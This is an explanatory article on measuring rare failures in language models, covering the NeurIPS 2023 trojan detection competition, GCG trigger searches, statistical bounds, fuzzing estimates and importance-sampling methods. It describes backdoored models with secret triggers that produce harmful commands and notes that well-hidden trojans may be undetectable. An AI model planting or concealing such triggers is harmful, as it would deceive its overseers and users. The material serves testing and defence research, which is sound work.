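*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, that ran this kind of test on language models. The organizers fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, to produce 100 malicious outputs, such as harmful system commands. Each output had ten secret triggers, many of them ordinary-looking sentences. Competitors received the model's weights, all 100 outputs, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 outputs, using at most two days on one A100 graphics processor.

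The organizers scored each entry in two ways. Recall compared every planted trigger with the most similar string the competitor had submitted, based on shared sequences of words. The attack score measured how closely the model's replies to the submitted strings matched the malicious outputs. These were some of the results, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Recall | Attack score |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
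| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

Random sentences resembling the known triggers score between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall because some word sequences match by chance. So although the winning team produced nearly all the malicious outputs, it was no better than guessing at recovering the triggers.

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) describe their team's winning entry in one of the tracks in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. In their own tests, their search produced every malicious output, but with strings the organizers had never planted. When they started GCG from the planted triggers, it stayed there in only about 33 percent of cases. In the rest, it moved to another string that made the malicious output even more likely.

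These unintended triggers make it hard to say how many planted failures the search recovered, because it recovered all 80 outputs but none of the 800 triggers. The count of outputs matters to a tester who wants to know whether any input can make the model misbehave. But an auditor who suspects tampering needs the triggers. Zou and colleagues showed that GCG can also force untampered models to write exact target texts, so a string that produces the malicious output is not evidence that anyone planted it.

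The gap between the two GCG attack scores also shows that a reader learns little from the name of a method. For the winning version, Straznickas and colleagues tuned the settings, which cut the average time per output from 120 to 17 seconds, and changed the loss to concentrate on the least likely target token. An auditor who ran the published code could have accurately reported that GCG found almost nothing.

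But the winning score probably overstates how well the search would do in a real audit. The competitors knew the exact outputs to look for. They also found that a search for one output went much faster if it started from a known trigger for an unrelated one, sometimes finishing in one to three steps. The fine-tuning had apparently linked the trojans inside the model, and there is no reason to expect natural failures to be linked this way.

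### No failures in 10,000 random trials

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 inputs at random and none of them fails. If the true failure rate were 0.0003, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.0003. In general, the 95 percent bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

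A rate of 0.0003 would still produce 300 failures in a million uses. The bound also requires independent random draws. A GCG run that tests 256,000 altered prompts without success does not show that the failure rate is below 3/256,000, because the prompts are all variations on a few strings the search selected.

Above all, the bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the inputs, and the failure rate can be very different under another distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) counted a reply as a failure if it ran to at least 20,000 tokens. They made each prompt by turning a random vector into 40 tokens, using the nearest embeddings in a chosen model. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated failure rate was 54.5 percent when the prompts came from its own embeddings and 0.93 percent when they came from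 those of Qwen3-0.6B.

### Learning from near misses

The zero-failure bound uses only whether each trial failed and leaves out any other information from the trial. For language models, Jones and colleagues instead use the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour, which can be above zero even if every sampled reply is harmless. They found that the highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the negative logarithm of the highest probability by roughly the same factor.

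Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has a probability of 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 has 0.001. The negative logarithms are 9.21 and 6.91, a ratio of 0.75. Applying this ratio twice more gives 3.89 for the worst query in 100,000, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.02. (The real method fits a line to the ten riskiest queries.)

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts made from 900 queries for a set of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. The method extrapolates by up to three orders of magnitude, but it assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

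### Good–Turing estimates in fuzzing

A fuzzer's runs also contain information besides crashes, because each one shows some behaviour, such as the path the program took. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats these behaviours like species in an ecological survey and applies the Good–Turing estimate:

chance that the next run shows something new ≈ behaviours seen exactly once / number of runs

If 5 behaviours occurred exactly once in 10,000 runs, the estimated probability that the next run shows a new behaviour is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. This is the fraction of runs that would have shown something new had they come last, because no other run showed the same behaviour.

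If crashes count as separate behaviours and none has occurred yet, the next run can crash only by showing new behaviour. The estimated chance of new behaviour is therefore also an approximate upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a vulnerability. In one of Böhme's examples, the estimate was 7 × 10⁻⁶ after 12 hours and 8 × 10⁻⁷ after 24. Even such small chances matter because a fuzzer makes so many runs. At a thousand runs per second, a chance of 8 × 10⁻⁷ still means new behaviour about every 21 minutes.

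### When the search adapts

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every run comes from the same distribution, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes its distribution whenever it saves a new seed. Suppose 10,000 mutations produce one input that gets past a header check, and nothing else new. The estimated chance that the next run does something new is then 1 in 10,000. But the fuzzer then mutates that input, and perhaps 1 in 20 of the results does something new, which makes the estimate 500 times too low for these runs.

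The estimate also recovers slowly. After 1,000 more runs, the fuzzer might have found 50 new behaviours, each seen once, which gives an estimate of 50/11,000, or 0.0045. That is still 11 times too low, because it includes the 10,000 earlier runs. A tester can avoid this bias by freezing the queue and basing the estimate only on a fresh batch of random mutations. The estimate then applies to a fuzzer that no longer adds inputs to its queue.

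A search can adapt without biasing its estimate of how often a model fails if it tracks how probable its samples are. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this while a model is writing its replies. As a simplified example, suppose a half-written reply represents a probability of 0.01 and looks likely to end badly. The method makes ten copies, each representing 0.001, and lets the model finish them separately. If three end badly, they add 0.003 to the estimate. Copying directs more computation to replies that look likely to fail but leaves the expected estimate unchanged, as long as each decision uses only past information. GCG and AFL don't track how much probability each sample represents, so their success rates can't be converted into probabilities this way.

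### Using gradients to estimate rare outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used gradients to estimate probabilities too small for random sampling. They tested small transformers with one, two and four layers on eight distributions of random input tokens. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. They computed reference values by running the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, but limited each estimation method to 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. With that many runs, random sampling would produce an event of probability 10⁻⁹ in about one of every 15,000 repetitions of the experiment.

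Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws failing inputs more often than they naturally occur and gives each one less weight. Suppose a one-token prompt causes a failure only if the token is "river", which normally comes up once in 1,000 draws. If we draw "river" half the time instead, each failure counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure. In 100 draws we expect 50 failures, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.002/100 = 0.001, the correct rate.

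Both methods use the gradient to choose which tokens to draw more often. One treats each position separately and favours tokens that should raise the target token's score according to the gradient. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, using the gradient to propose token swaps, much as GCG does. Its rule for accepting or rejecting swaps makes high-scoring inputs more common by an amount that the weights can correct for.

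Wu and Hilton also tried two methods that extrapolate from ordinary runs without looking for an input that produces the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. If the target trails by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, the gap must be five standard deviations from its average for the target to have the highest score, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The other method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each run's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different runs. This turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be.

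Importance sampling gave the best results, and both approaches beat random sampling. But this ranking depended on a correction that a tester could not make in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it never found an input that produced them. Such an estimator can therefore fail in the same way as the search it is meant to check.

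### Estimating without finding a failing input

Parulekar and Liu avoid these zeros by searching the model's activations instead of its inputs. Their method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many typical activations, keeps those in which the target token comes closest to being the model's top prediction, generates new ones that do at least as well, and repeats. If one activation in ten passes each stage, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million.

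The method generates new activations using the gradient of a probability distribution fitted to ordinary activations. This gradient keeps the search from drifting into values the model would hardly ever produce, but it does not point toward the rare output. In tuning experiments, replacing these guided moves with random ones roughly doubled the typical error score, even with twice as many moves.

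Under a scoring rule that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD outperformed it when the rule penalized underestimates more, because QLD tends to guess too high. Underestimates are more dangerous for someone deciding whether to trust a search that found no failure, so QLD may be safer even though it is less accurate. Both methods can also count activations that no actual text would produce. The reference values are also noisy for the rarest tokens, since an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should occur only about four times in 2³² runs.

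Wu and Hilton give an example of estimating the probability of an output without finding an input that produces it. Nobody knows how to find an input whose SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit number, is zero. But if the bits behave like fair coins, a random input has about a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of having a hash of zero. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* applies similar reasoning to neural networks by passing an approximate probability distribution through the network without running any particular input. The method clearly beat random sampling on wide networks, but those networks had random weights rather than trained ones.

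### Estimates for larger models

For full-sized language models, researchers have mostly used other ways of making failures more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making an unsafe version of a model by changing its activations, sampling replies from it, and reweighting them to match the original model. With 500 samples, this method can estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴ that a given query produces a harmful reply. At that probability, 500 samples from the original model would include no harmful replies about 95 percent of the time.

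*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports a method that learns which inputs a model tends to get wrong and samples more of them. The method measured error rates of 0.01 to 0.1 percent with a standard error of about 1 percent of the rate. Random sampling would need about 100 million trials to match that precision for an error rate of 0.01 percent.

Eshra and colleagues' method uses only a model's replies. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they started with 1,000 random prompts, kept the 100 with the longest replies, generated 900 similar prompts, and repeated this until replies reached 20,000 tokens. After three rounds of keeping one prompt in ten, 33.5 percent of the prompts passed that length, so the estimated probability that a random prompt would do so was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 0.0003. This took 3,700 runs, in which random sampling would have found about one such reply. In the four cases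 where they could compare the method with random sampling, the average estimates agreed.

A sampler that concentrates on failures can still miss some of them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that training a model to produce a rare event more often can make it favour a few easily discovered versions of that event, which makes the estimates unstable. In controlled tests, the method worked on events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, while a method that made local changes to the text found no events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

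### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Even a perfect estimate of a model's failure rate applies only to the distribution of prompts it assumes. Suppose a model misbehaves only after a secret phrase of 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 32,000. A random 20-token prompt matches the phrase with a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰. That estimate would be correct for random prompts, but anyone who knew the phrase could cause the failure every time.

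Good–Turing estimates have a similar limit. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) says that they apply to an attacker who has no more resources than the tester and no better fuzzer. An attacker who reads the code, or solves a path constraint that the fuzzer could satisfy only by guessing, draws inputs from a different distribution. Jones and colleagues likewise did not test their forecasts against people who adapt their queries to the model's replies.

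Planted failures don't close this gap, since an attacker can choose a trigger unlike any the tester planted. Straznickas and colleagues note that finding a well-hidden trojan could be impossible under certain cryptographic assumptions. Maloyan and colleagues reported that published work had demonstrated this only for toy models by 2024, but they thought it might extend to transformers.
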